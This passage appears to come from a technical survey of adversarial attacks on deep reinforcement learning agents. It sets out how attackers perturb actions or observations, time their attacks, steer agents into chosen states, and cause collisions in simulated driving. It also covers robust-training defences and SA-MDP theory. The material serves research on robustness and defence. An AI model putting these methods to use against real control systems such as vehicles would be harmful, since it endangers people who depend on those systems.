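| Myopic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Look-ahead, L1 over time | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Look-ahead, L2 over time | 0.94 | 0.78 | 2.57 | 0.67 | 0.04 |

Each row adds up to 5. The L1 version saves everything for two steps, while the L2 version attacks almost continuously.

Lee and colleagues found that the L2 version usually did more damage than the L1 version, which concentrates the perturbation. The L1 version tended to switch off the vertical thruster for a moment, and the agent could often fire it again in time to avoid a crash. The agent had no such respite under the L2 version. Actuator limits also cap large perturbations. A Lunar Lander command has a range of only 2, so if all 3 units at step 3 went into one command, at least one unit would have no effect.

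### Results on Lunar Lander

Lee and colleagues compared the attacks over ten episodes for each setting. With $B = 3$ and $H = 5$, only the look-ahead attack clearly reduced the PPO agent's return, while the myopic attack, with 0.6 per step, seemed harmless. With $B = 5$, the myopic attack also had a visible effect, but the look-ahead attack was much more damaging. Spreading the same $B$ over ten steps instead of five generally weakened the attacks. The look-ahead attack was also usually stronger on a two-legged walker and three MuJoCo robots, though its advantage shrank or disappeared once the budget was large enough for the myopic attack to do most of the possible damage.

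A small effect from the myopic attack is therefore poor evidence that an agent is safe. It's less clear how much of the look-ahead attack's advantage comes from planning. If the unrestricted perturbations were all large and equal, the L2 version would still allocate 2.24, 1.38, 0.80, 0.41 and 0.17 to successive steps, because it subtracts what it has used from its budget and replans. It would perturb the victim most at the start of every five steps, even though no step was a better time to attack than another. Comparing it with an attack that has the same uneven allocation but no simulator would show how much the planning contributes.

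None of these perturbations is small. A budget of 0.6 is 30% of the range of a Lunar Lander command. Lee and colleagues left detection to future work. The attacker also needs access to the victim's network, the command channel and the training simulator. Lee and colleagues put the copied simulator in the right state by replaying all the victim's actions from the start of the episode with the same random seed, which they acknowledge is slow. To attack a real machine, the attacker would need an accurate model of it and a good reading of its current state.

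The look-ahead attack perturbed the vertical thruster more than the side thrusters in all but one of the episodes that Lee and colleagues broke down by actuator. In one episode, the lander touched down, rose again and hovered until time ran out, losing reward for the fuel it burned. After about 270 steps, the attack stopped perturbing the sideways command. The vertical thruster was also the main target in an agent trained with a variant of DQN, and the left hip was the most frequent target in the two-legged walker.

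Lee and colleagues suggest using the attack to find an agent's weak actuators. The attack gives indirect evidence of weakness, because it puts the perturbation where its stand-in for the return changes fastest. If a PPO policy varies its vertical command less than its sideways command, its probability density falls faster in the vertical direction, so the gradient points that way regardless of the effect on the return. Attacking each thruster separately with the same budget would be a more direct test.

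### Can a policy defend itself?

Although the attacker changes the action after the policy has chosen it, the policy can still defend against the attack by choosing actions that leave room for error. A driver who knows that the steering sometimes jerks can keep further from the edge of the road, and a lander can slow down earlier.

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) turned this idea into two models. In both, the agent chooses an action $a$, an adversary chooses an action $\bar{a}$, and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's influence.

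- In the probabilistic model, the environment receives $\bar{a}$ with probability $\alpha$ and $a$ otherwise.
- In the noisy model, the environment always receives the mixture $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$.

With $\alpha$ = 0.1, an agent action of 1 and an adversary action of −1, the probabilistic model delivers 1 on an average of nine steps out of ten and −1 on the other. The noisy model delivers 0.8 on every step. Both average 0.8, but the probabilistic model resembles an occasional shove, while the noisy model resembles a constant drag, such as extra weight.

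The best defence also differs between the two models. Tessler and colleagues prove that the probabilistic model always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. In the noisy model, the agent may do better by choosing at random. The two actions combine, so the adversary's best choice can depend on what the agent is about to do, and randomness makes that harder to predict. In the probabilistic model, only one of the two actions takes effect at each step, so the agent gains nothing by hiding its choice. The attacks of Lee and colleagues are harsher in this respect, because their attacker sees the chosen action before changing it.

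Tessler and colleagues then trained agents for MuJoCo tasks alongside a learned adversary, using a version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous actions. They tested the trained agents with changed body masses and with some actions replaced by random ones. In most tasks, both kinds of robust agent outperformed ordinary DDPG agents, even without any disturbance. In a pole-balancing task, however, the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary training. One explanation they offer is that the adversary was too strong for the agent to learn the task. These tests show robustness to random disturbances and changes in mass, but they don't show whether the agents could withstand an attacker looking for the most harmful action.

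Tan and colleagues ran that test on Lunar Lander. They trained PPO agents under the myopic attack with a budget of 1, then measured the agents' rewards with and without the attack. On their scale, a reward of 2.5 to 3.0 means the lander landed and shut off its engines, 1.0 to 2.5 means it landed but left them running, and anything lower means it crashed or flew away.

| Training | Attack used | Reward without attack | Reward under attack |
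|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L1 | 2.21 | 0.74 |
| Against the L1 attack | L1 | 2.21 | 2.39 |
| Ordinary | L2 | 2.21 | 0.60 |
| Against the L2 attack | L2 | 1.74 | 2.00 |

A policy can learn to cope with perturbed actions, at least when the budget leaves it enough control. But the agents faced the same attack in testing as in training, and both trained versions did better with the attack than without it, so they may have learned to rely on that particular disturbance. The table doesn't show how they would do against the look-ahead attack.

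### Observation and action attacks as changes of policy

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that attacks on observations and attacks on actions are essentially the same thing. Suppose an attacker replaces each state $s$ with a false observation $h(s)$. The victim then behaves in state $s$ exactly like an unattacked agent with the policy

$$\pi_h(\cdot \mid s) = \pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$$

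An attacker who changes the action directly also replaces $\pi$ with another policy. Once the new policy is fixed, the victim's return depends only on how that policy performs in the environment, not on which kind of attack produced it. Sun and colleagues use this result to search first for harmful policies and then for the observations that produce them.

However, the two kinds of attack can produce different policies. An observation attack can only produce behaviour that the victim already shows on some nearby input. If a Pong agent moves its paddle down for every picture within the perturbation budget, an observation attack cannot make it move up, but an action attack can replace "down" with "up".

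With continuous actions, an observation attack can sometimes change the action more than a direct attack on the action can. For example, a car's steering command might rise from −1 to 1 as its measured distance from the centre of the lane goes from −0.02 to 0.02, and stay constant beyond that range. Near the centre, shifting the measurement by 0.01 changes the command by 0.5, while an action attacker with a budget of 0.1 can change it by only 0.1. If the car is 0.1 from the centre, the same shift in the measurement has no effect, but the action attacker can still change the command by 0.1.

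Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent that resists observation attacks may still fail under action attacks. They propose training agents against policy changes in general. This would protect against both kinds of attack, but only if the changes used in training cover everything each attacker can do. Their formula assumes a victim that reacts only to its current input. If the victim has a memory, false observations stay in it and can affect later decisions, whereas an action attack leaves the memory accurate.

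### Black-box attacks on actions

Lee and colleagues (2020) replaced the gradient with a second reinforcement learning agent. This adversary learns by trial and error what to add to the victim's commands, treating the victim as part of its environment. It still needs a working copy of the victim and of the environment to practise on. The adversary was trained to steer a simulated robot to a place chosen by the attacker. It was rewarded for bringing the robot closer to that place and penalized whenever the robot reached its own goal.

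Lee and colleagues tested two robots, one simple and one with two driven wheels and harder dynamics. They trained five victims for each robot and gave the adversary either the victim's observations and commands or only the commands. Both versions also received the distance to the attacker's goal. With the commands alone, the adversary brought the simple robot to the attacker's goals about 11 times per 1,000 steps, while the robot reached its own goals less than once. With the observations added, the adversary succeeded about six times. On the wheeled robot, it succeeded about five times with the commands alone and about one and a half times with the observations added. Many of the adversaries given observations barely learned to attack. An ideal adversary could ignore inputs it didn't need, so the result means the extra inputs made training harder, not that they were useless.

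Some victims were much harder to steer than others. Lee and colleagues trained 15 more victims for the wheeled robot and found that the policies that most often used commands at the limits, −1 or 1, were the hardest to steer, possibly because pushing such a command further has no effect and reversing it takes a large perturbation. Earlier work found that smooth policies resist observation attacks better, and a policy that switches abruptly between −1 and 1 is not smooth. Protecting an agent against one kind of attack may therefore expose it to the other. Constant switching between the limits also wears out real machines.

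Further training against an already trained adversary helped victims resist attack. Among victims that were vulnerable at the start, it cut the attacker's successes from about 11 to six and raised the victims' own from about one to nearly six, but it lowered their score from 11.5 to 9.4 when there was no attack. Training the victim from scratch under attack failed, whether the adversary was already trained or learned at the same time.

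*Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a tree search to attack agents that are still learning. The attacker wants the agent to learn a target policy. If the agent chooses an action close to the target policy's, the attacker leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the attacker replaces it with the action that seems to lead to the lowest return, so every alternative to the target policy looks bad to the agent.

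To find these bad actions without a model of the environment, the attacker divides the range of possible actions into halves, quarters and so on, forming a tree. For each part, the attacker estimates the return as the average seen so far minus a margin for uncertainty. The attacker follows the branch with the lower estimate and divides a part further after trying it often enough. Rarely tried parts have a wide margin and therefore a low estimate, so the attacker keeps exploring them.

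In two simple movement tasks with ten steps per episode, agents trained with PPO or TD3 (an improved version of DDPG) chose an action close to the target action on more than 98% of the states tested. DDPG agents did so on about 99% of states in the easier task, but only 71% to 73% in the other. The attacker had to intervene less often as training went on, because the agents increasingly chose the target actions themselves. The method can't teach an agent the worst possible policy, since the attacker would have nothing worse to punish it with.

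Wu and colleagues also list this method as an attack on trained policies, but its experiments and guarantees concern an agent that learns from the altered actions. If the victim's policy is fixed, an attacker could still use the tree to look for harmful actions, but the victim would never learn the target policy.

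## Choosing when to attack

In Pong, the ball is usually too far from the paddle for a wrong move to matter, so an attacker who perturbs every frame wastes most of the effort and is easier to detect. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) made the choice of steps part of the attack. An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible sets of steps to attack, which is 1,024 for ten steps and more than $10^{120}$ for 400.

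They wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{b_1,\dots,b_L,\;\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L} R_1(\bar{s}_1,\dots,\bar{s}_L)$$

$$\text{with} \quad \bar{s}_t = s_t + b_t\delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma$$

Here $R_1$ is the expected return from the first step, $\delta_t$ is the perturbation for step $t$, and $b_t$ is 1 if the attacker uses that perturbation and 0 otherwise. The cap $\Gamma$ on the number of attacked steps is much smaller than $L$.

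This is a mixed integer program, which combines on/off variables with continuous ones and is hard to solve in general. Because each attack can change what the agent observes later, the attacker can't find the best perturbation for each step separately and then keep the best few. An exhaustive search is impractical even with the cap, because there are about 83 billion ways to choose five steps out of 400, and the attacker would have to find five perturbations for each choice.

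### The preference-gap rule

Lin and colleagues replaced the exact problem with a rule that considers only the current step. The attacker computes the gap between the probabilities of the victim's most and least preferred actions,

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

and attacks if the gap is at least some threshold $\beta$. The reasoning is that a well-trained agent has no strong preference when any action will do, and a strong one when a mistake would be costly.

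For a DQN agent, the attacker uses the same softmax as Huang and colleagues, but first divides the Q-values by a constant $T$ called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal. With $T = 1$, the value Lin and colleagues used, two example states give:

| Q-values | Probabilities | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.97 |

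An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 would attack only in the second state. The threshold controls how often the attacker strikes but doesn't enforce the cap $\Gamma$, since an episode with many large gaps will trigger many attacks.

Once the rule selects a step, the attacker perturbs the observation to make the victim take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues allowed a change of about 0.007 per pixel, a little under two brightness levels in an 8-bit image. In one game of Pong, an attack at step 84, when the ball was close, changed the agent's action from "up" to "down", and the agent missed the ball. An attack at step 25, when the ball was far away, had no effect on the reward.

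They tested DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. For each agent, they looked for the lowest share of attacked steps that reduced the return as much as attacking every step. On average, attacking 25% of the steps was enough. They did not report what happens when the attacker picks 25% of the steps at random, so this result alone doesn't show how much the rule for choosing steps contributed.

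Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, made a similar comparison with a different rule. They attacked an A3C agent in Pong with FGSM only when the victim's own value estimate $V(s)$ was above 1.4, aiming to disrupt the agent when it was close to winning a point. About 120 of these attacks per episode did far more damage than about 125 attacks on every tenth frame. Timing mattered here, though the evidence comes from one game and one training algorithm.

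But a high value doesn't always mean the next action matters. If the ball has already passed the opponent's paddle, the agent will win the point whatever it does. If the ball is about to reach the agent's paddle, the expected return may be lower, but one wrong move can lose the point. The preference gap is better for telling these situations apart because it compares actions.

Kos and Song also tried computing a new perturbation on every tenth frame and reusing it on the nine frames in between. This worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Reusing perturbations saves computation, but the attacker still has to change every frame.

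### Where the rule goes wrong

An A3C agent may learn to choose "left" 99% of the time even if "left" is only slightly better than "right", so a strong preference doesn't always mean that a mistake would do much harm. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw this problem in the driving simulator TORCS. The preference-gap rule tended to attack on straight stretches, where the agent had a strong preference but a mistake did little harm. It needed about 80 attacked steps in a 400-step episode to do as much damage as their own method did with one, mostly near a corner, where the car was less stable. The rule did better in Atari games, needing six steps in Pong and five in Breakout, compared with two for their method.

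The rule also tends to choose moments when the victim strongly prefers one action, which makes it hard to mislead. It needs a list of actions to compare, so it doesn't work for agents with continuous actions.

For DQN agents, the gap also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but the Q-values in the first example become 10, 9 and 8, and the gap rises from 0.07 to 0.58. Dividing every reward by ten changes the Q-values in the second example to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the gap falls from 0.97 to 0.17. An attacker using a threshold of 0.5 would then reverse its decision in both states. The gap also can't exceed 1, so it barely distinguishes Q-values of 5, 1 and 0 from 50, 10 and 0, although the worst action loses ten times as much expected reward in the second case.

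The attacker can avoid this compression by using the difference between the Q-values themselves. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar method for teams, where the attacker must also choose which agents to attack. The attacker favours the steps at which an attack should most reduce the team's Q-value over the next several steps.

Planning over several steps matters because some steps are important only for what they set up. Suppose the ball in Pong is 20 steps away and the paddle is already in the right place. One wrong move does no harm because the agent can move back, but ten in a row may leave the paddle too far away to return in time. The gap between the actions' Q-values may still be small at each of those steps, since a Q-value is the return expected if the agent acts undisturbed afterwards.

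Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, found evidence of this in control tasks. Their attacker blocks commands instead of perturbing observations, so the machine keeps applying the last command it received. They compared an attacker trained by reinforcement learning with a greedy attacker, which blocks a command only if a one-step simulation predicts that the system will become less stable. They did not apply this test to the trained attacker, because it would rule out early blocks that do no immediate harm but are needed to cause a crash later. Against a standard controller for a simulated quadrotor, the greedy attacker failed to cause a crash in 42% of episodes, while the trained attacker always succeeded.

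Against the same type of controller on a pendulum and a cart-pole, the trained attacker attacked immediately and blocked an average of about 22 consecutive steps. A pause would have given the controller a chance to recover. An attacker may do better to wait in a different task, because these systems fall over without constant correction and so have no quiet periods like those in Pong.

Good timing can't make up for steering the agent towards the wrong action. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a small grid world. At one junction, the agent would normally move right, and the attack can only change this to a move down. Neither move leads to the square with a reward of −1, so the attacker can't produce the worst outcome, whichever steps it attacks.

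### Steering the agent to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues also proposed an attack with a different aim, which they called the enchanting attack. The attacker chooses a target state and tries to bring the agent there within $H$ steps. This requires a model that predicts what the screen will look like after a given sequence of actions. The attacker can train it without any information from the victim. At each step, the attack then works as follows:

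1. Sample 2,000 sequences of $H$ actions and predict the final picture for each.
2. Keep the 400 sequences whose final pictures are closest to the target, and adjust the sampling probabilities to favour similar sequences.
3. Repeat the sampling and selection several times, then take the best sequence.
4. Perturb the observation so that the victim takes the first action in that sequence.
5. Observe the real result and plan again from there.

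Planning again at every step lets the attacker recover if the victim doesn't take the intended action, much as replanning helps the look-ahead attack.

To create targets that an agent could reach, Lin and colleagues saved a game at one of ten points, took $H$ random actions and recorded the resulting picture. They then restored the saved game and launched the attack. For targets up to about 40 steps away, it succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pacman, Pong and Qbert. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies appear or move at random. The model couldn't predict these enemies accurately, so the attacker based its plans on inaccurate predictions.

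The success measure was the distance between the final picture and the target picture. This is a loose test in a game such as Pong, where the ball covers only a few pixels and most of the screen never changes. The target states also came from random play and were not chosen to be harmful. Steering an agent into a particular harmful state may be harder, especially if the agent has learned to stay well away from it.

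### Learning when to attack

The critical point attack, which Sun and colleagues compared with the preference-gap rule, also predicts future states, but uses them to decide when to attack. The attacker predicts the state the agent will reach in a few steps if left alone, and the state it would reach after each possible sequence of wrong actions. If the most harmful sequence makes a large enough difference, the attacker carries it out. Otherwise, it waits and repeats the calculation at the next step.

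The attacker has to define "harmful" for each task. In TORCS, Sun and colleagues used the car's distance from the centre of the road. They also tried predicted rewards, but these became inaccurate over longer periods. Schott and colleagues list the attack as needing one pass through a network once the attacker has trained the model. But in TORCS it needed about 600 predictions at every step, because the attacker tried 200 steering angles and predicted three steps ahead for each.

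Their second method, the antagonist attack, needs no such definition. The attacker trains another agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, this agent decides whether to attack and which action to induce, up to a fixed number of attacks. The method needed to attack three steps in Pong and Breakout, and between one and five in four MuJoCo tasks. The Pong and Breakout figures cover a single life or point, so they aren't directly comparable with the 25% of a whole episode that Lin and colleagues reported.

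*Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) adapts this approach to a simulated car turning left across traffic. The adversary also sees how many attacks it has left and the victim's next action. It earns a reward only for a collision. If its reward were the negative of the victim's, it might learn only to slow the car down. The table shows the share of episodes that ended in a collision, with the average number of attacks in brackets. Episodes lasted at most 30 steps, and all the attacks used FGSM. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another algorithm for continuous actions, and FNI-RL is a driving method designed for safety.

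| Victim | No attack | Attack at every step | Learned timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) |
| SAC | 0% | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) |
| TD3 | 20% | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) |

Fan and colleagues found that attacking at two or three well-chosen steps did nearly as much damage as attacking throughout. When they raised the cap from five attacks to ten against FNI-RL, the adversary still used only about three. However, their driving task was a left turn, which has an obvious dangerous moment, and they left longer drives to future work. They also call the attack black-box, although FGSM needs gradients from the victim or a substitute model.

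A tight cap on attacks can make the adversary hard to train, because it has few chances to try an attack and learn from the result. Fan, Lei and Chang (2025), in *Sharpening the Spear*, allowed only four attacks per episode. Against a TD3 driver making the left turn, adversaries trained from scratch caused collisions in an average of 39% of episodes, though results varied widely between training runs. The average rose to about 80%, with little variation, when the adversary began by imitating successful attacks from earlier experiments and relied on them less as it improved. Imitation didn't help when the TD3 driver was merging onto a main road, where the collision rate was 66% without it and 56% with it.

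*STA* (Xiong and Chang, 2026) trained an adversary to choose both when to attack a driving agent and which input to delay. The adversary can replace either the camera image or the speed and route data with a reading from ten steps earlier. A PPO driver collided in 35.6% of episodes under this attack, compared with 16.8% under an adversary that learned when to use PGD perturbations. The delay adversary also used fewer attacks, about 24 instead of 29. When a random input was delayed at random times, the driver collided in only 4% of episodes, compared with 6.8% without any attack. Delays alone therefore do little harm, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the adversary's success comes from its timing and how much from its choice of input.

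The advantage also depended on the victim. Against a driver designed to resist perturbed observations, the delays caused collisions in 18.6% of episodes, compared with 32.2% for the PGD attack. The attacker could also strike up to 30 times in an episode of at most 50 steps, so these results are weak evidence about attackers who can strike only a few times.

### Agents with memory

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested how timing affects agents with a memory. They used four agents from the Dreamer family, which learn a model of their environment and keep a running summary of what they have seen. The attacker followed fixed schedules in four simulated control tasks. For R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents overall, an attack on its value estimates gave these scores, averaged over several perturbation sizes, where 1 is the maximum:

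| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.44 |
| First half of the episode | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.74 |
| Every second frame | 0.68 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.89 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.94 |

Random noise on every sixth frame had almost no effect, giving 0.96. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that the clean frames in between let the agent correct its memory. They also attribute the greater harm from early attacks partly to errors that remain in memory. But early attacks could also do more harm to an agent without memory, because a robot that falls over early has more of the episode left in which to lose reward. None of these schedules depends on what the agent is doing, so the weak results for every fourth or sixth frame don't rule out a strong attack on the same number of well-chosen frames.

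## The worst-case attack on observations

An agent that withstands one attack may still fail under a stronger one, so an evaluator wants to know the lowest return that any attack within the budget could cause. Zhang and colleagues formalized this problem as the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) in the 2020 paper that introduced the maximal action difference attack. They proved that the worst-case adversary against a fixed victim is the solution to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

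### A decision process with false observations

An SA-MDP has the five parts of an ordinary Markov decision process and one more, a set $B(s)$ for every state $s$. This set contains the states that the attacker may show the victim when the true state is $s$. Each step goes as follows:

1. The attacker sees the true state $s$ and chooses a false state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$.
2. The victim sees only $\hat{s}$ and draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})$.
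3. The environment pays a reward and moves to the next state, based on the action and the true state $s$.

In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation within $\epsilon$ of the true one in the infinity norm. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) still uses this set and lists six earlier papers that do the same. The set limits the size of each perturbation but lets the attacker act at every step. One can cap the number of attacks by adding the number remaining to the state.

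Two older models resemble the SA-MDP. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent also receives imperfect observations, but their probabilities are fixed in advance, whereas the attacker in an SA-MDP chooses the observations based on the victim's policy. In a robust Markov decision process, the adversary changes what an action does, for example by making a robot heavier, whereas the attacker in an SA-MDP changes only what the agent observes.

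Let $V(s)$ be the victim's expected return from state $s$ under the worst-case adversary. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

From the inside out, the terms are:

- $R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')$ is the reward for this step plus the discounted value of the next state. That value is also a worst-case value, so it includes the damage from all later attacks.
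- $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of the next state, which depends on the true state.
- $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$ is the probability of the action, which depends on the false state.
- The minimum means that the attacker shows the allowed state with the lowest resulting total.

To solve the equation for a small problem, one starts with any guess for $V$, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Zhang and colleagues proved that each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 50 rounds reduce the largest error to at most about 0.5% of its original size.

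### The attacker's problem as reinforcement learning

From the attacker's point of view, a victim that no longer learns is just another part of the environment. The attacker sees a state, chooses a false state to show, and something happens. This is a Markov decision process in which the attacker is the agent:

- its states are the true states of the original environment;
- its actions are the false states in $B(s)$;
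- its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, so $-r$ when the victim receives $r$;
- its transition function combines the victim's policy with the original environment:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker choose any state but penalize states outside $B(s)$ so heavily that choosing one never benefits the attacker.

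Standard results about Markov decision processes then apply to the attacker. Under mild conditions, an optimal adversary exists. It doesn't need to randomise or remember earlier steps, and the same adversary is optimal from every starting state.

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, had already described the attack as a Markov decision process. By changing only the reward, they could also model attackers with other goals, such as guiding the victim to particular states or making it waste energy. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the construction to attackers who can change any combination of observations, actions, rewards and the true state. If the victim remembers part of the past, the attacker's state must include that history. They proved that an optimal attack can be computed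 in time polynomial in the number of states, observations and actions.

### Myopic and far-sighted attacks

A small example shows what an attacker gains by planning for later attacks. The discount factor is 0.9, and the victim has three actions:

- "Left" pays 1 and ends the episode.
- "Middle" pays 0 and ends the episode.
- "Right" pays 0.2 and leads to a narrow ledge. From there the agent can expect 0.5 if the attacker leaves it alone and −10 if the attacker strikes again.

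The victim prefers "left". Suppose the attacker can induce any of the three actions by showing a suitable false state.

| Action | Value if the attacker then stops | Value if the attacker continues |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65 | 0.2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.8 |

The first column of values contains the victim's own Q-values. An attacker who uses them, as Pattanaik and colleagues did, picks "middle", and the victim ends with 0. The worst-case adversary picks "right" and attacks again on the ledge, for a return of −8.8. The victim's Q-values correctly identify "middle" as the best choice for a single attack, but they can mislead an attacker who intends to continue.

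Russo and Proutiere derived an equation that makes the difference exact. Write $\nu$ for the attacker's rule, which turns a true state into a false one, and $\pi \circ \nu$ for the victim's behaviour under it. For a deterministic victim, the attacker's own Q-value for showing $\hat{s}$ is

$$Q^{\nu}(s, \hat{s}) = -Q^{\pi \circ \nu}(s, \pi(\hat{s}))$$

The attacker should therefore look for the action with the lowest Q-value, as in the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, but use the Q-values of the victim under attack.

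The myopic attack is also the first round of policy iteration, a standard method for solving Markov decision processes. The method alternates between computing the Q-values of the current rule and changing the rule to the best choice under those values. If the attacker's first rule is to do nothing, the relevant Q-values are the victim's own, and the improved rule is the myopic attack. In the example, the attacker then induces "middle" at the start and strikes on the ledge. The second round accounts for the strike on the ledge, which lowers the value of "right" to −8.8, so the attacker switches to inducing "right". With exact Q-values, each round does at least as much damage as the one before, and the process ends with a worst-case adversary.

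The benefit of planning ahead depends on the task. Russo and Proutiere built a six-by-six grid in which the agent tries to reach one of two opposite corners and loses a point for every step. The attacker can report a neighbouring square instead of the real one. Under the optimal attack, the agent never reached a corner from 27 of the 34 starting squares. It never reached one from 26 squares under the attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, and from only 10 under that of Huang and colleagues. In this grid, most of the improvement came from aiming for the worst action, and planning ahead added very little.

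Planning mattered more in the control tasks, where an adversary was trained with DDPG and a budget of $\epsilon = 0.05$. The figures are average losses of discounted return for the policy the adversary was trained against.

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, discrete actions | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Cart-pole | DQN | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.0% | 10.4% |
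| Lunar Lander | DDPG | none | 17.9% |

The gradient attack was the best of those Pattanaik and colleagues tried. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of foresight, because the gradient attack also depends on the accuracy of the victim's value estimates.

### Why no policy may be best

In an ordinary Markov decision process, at least one policy is best from every starting state, and at least one such policy is deterministic. Zhang and colleagues proved that neither statement holds for a victim in an SA-MDP, using an example with three states arranged in a circle. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next one. It earns 1 for moving out of state 1 and for staying in state 2 or state 3, and nothing otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show any of the three states at any time. The returns under the worst-case adversary are:

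| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Stay or move with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without an attacker, the first policy earns 1 at every step, for a return of 100. Under attack it earns nothing, because the attacker can always show it a state that makes it choose the wrong action. The same is true of every deterministic policy that stays in one state and moves in another. The only other deterministic policies stay everywhere or move everywhere, and from state 1 both do worse than choosing at random. The random policy chooses each action with the same probability whatever it sees, so false observations can't affect it. The best policy under attack may therefore not be deterministic.

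The second theorem concerns memoryless policies, which choose an action from the current observation alone. A policy that is best from every state must earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always stay" does, and at least 50 from state 1, as the random policy does. To earn 100 from state 2, the agent must always stay when it is there. Since the attacker can show it any of the three states, it must stay whichever state it observes. But then it earns nothing from state 1, so no memoryless policy is best from every state.

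Zhang and colleagues left open whether memory would help. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) used the same example to prove that memory doesn't guarantee a best policy either. To earn anything from state 1 when the attacker reports the truth, the agent must at some point move after seeing only state 1. An attacker can show the same sequence when the agent is in state 3. The agent then moves out of state 3 and loses reward, so it can't earn the full 100 from there.

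The difficulty disappears if one specifies how likely each starting state is. If all three are equally likely, for example, "always stay" averages 66.7 and the random policy 50, so the two can be ranked. Kaplowitz and colleagues proved that an optimal policy exists when these probabilities are specified, provided both sides may use memory. The theorems therefore mean that "the most robust policy" may be undefined without those probabilities, not that defending an agent is hopeless.

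Memory can help either the agent or the attacker. Kaplowitz and colleagues computed near-exact solutions for a version of the Atari game Freeway with 12 decisions and two similar-looking starting positions. The agent's expected return was 0.857 without an attacker, 0.817 when both sides had memory, and about 0.759 when neither did. But in an artificial game with two decisions, giving both sides memory lowered the agent's value from 0.25 to 0, because the attacker could adapt its false reports to the agent's first action.

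Finding a good defensive policy is also harder than finding a good attack. McMahan and colleagues proved that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can change observations, so no known method solves all such problems quickly. Attacking a fixed victim does not, in principle, pose this difficulty.

### Errors of the network and weaknesses of the policy

A policy can fail under attack for two reasons. Its neural network may process a slightly altered observation incorrectly. In Pong, for example, an invisible change to the picture can make the agent mistake the ball's position. The policy may also rely on information that the attacker can falsify, so that it would fail even with a perfect network. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) separated these two causes in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* by using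 an agent without a neural network.

In one experiment, an agent moved through a gridworld, a small map of squares, towards a target worth +1, and some squares contained traps worth −1. The agent followed an optimal policy, computed exactly and stored as a table with one entry per square, so the policy had no approximation error. The attacker could report any of the four neighbouring squares instead of the true one. Without an attack, the agent easily reached the target. Under the optimal adversary, it repeatedly walked into a trap, and its undiscounted return fell without limit.

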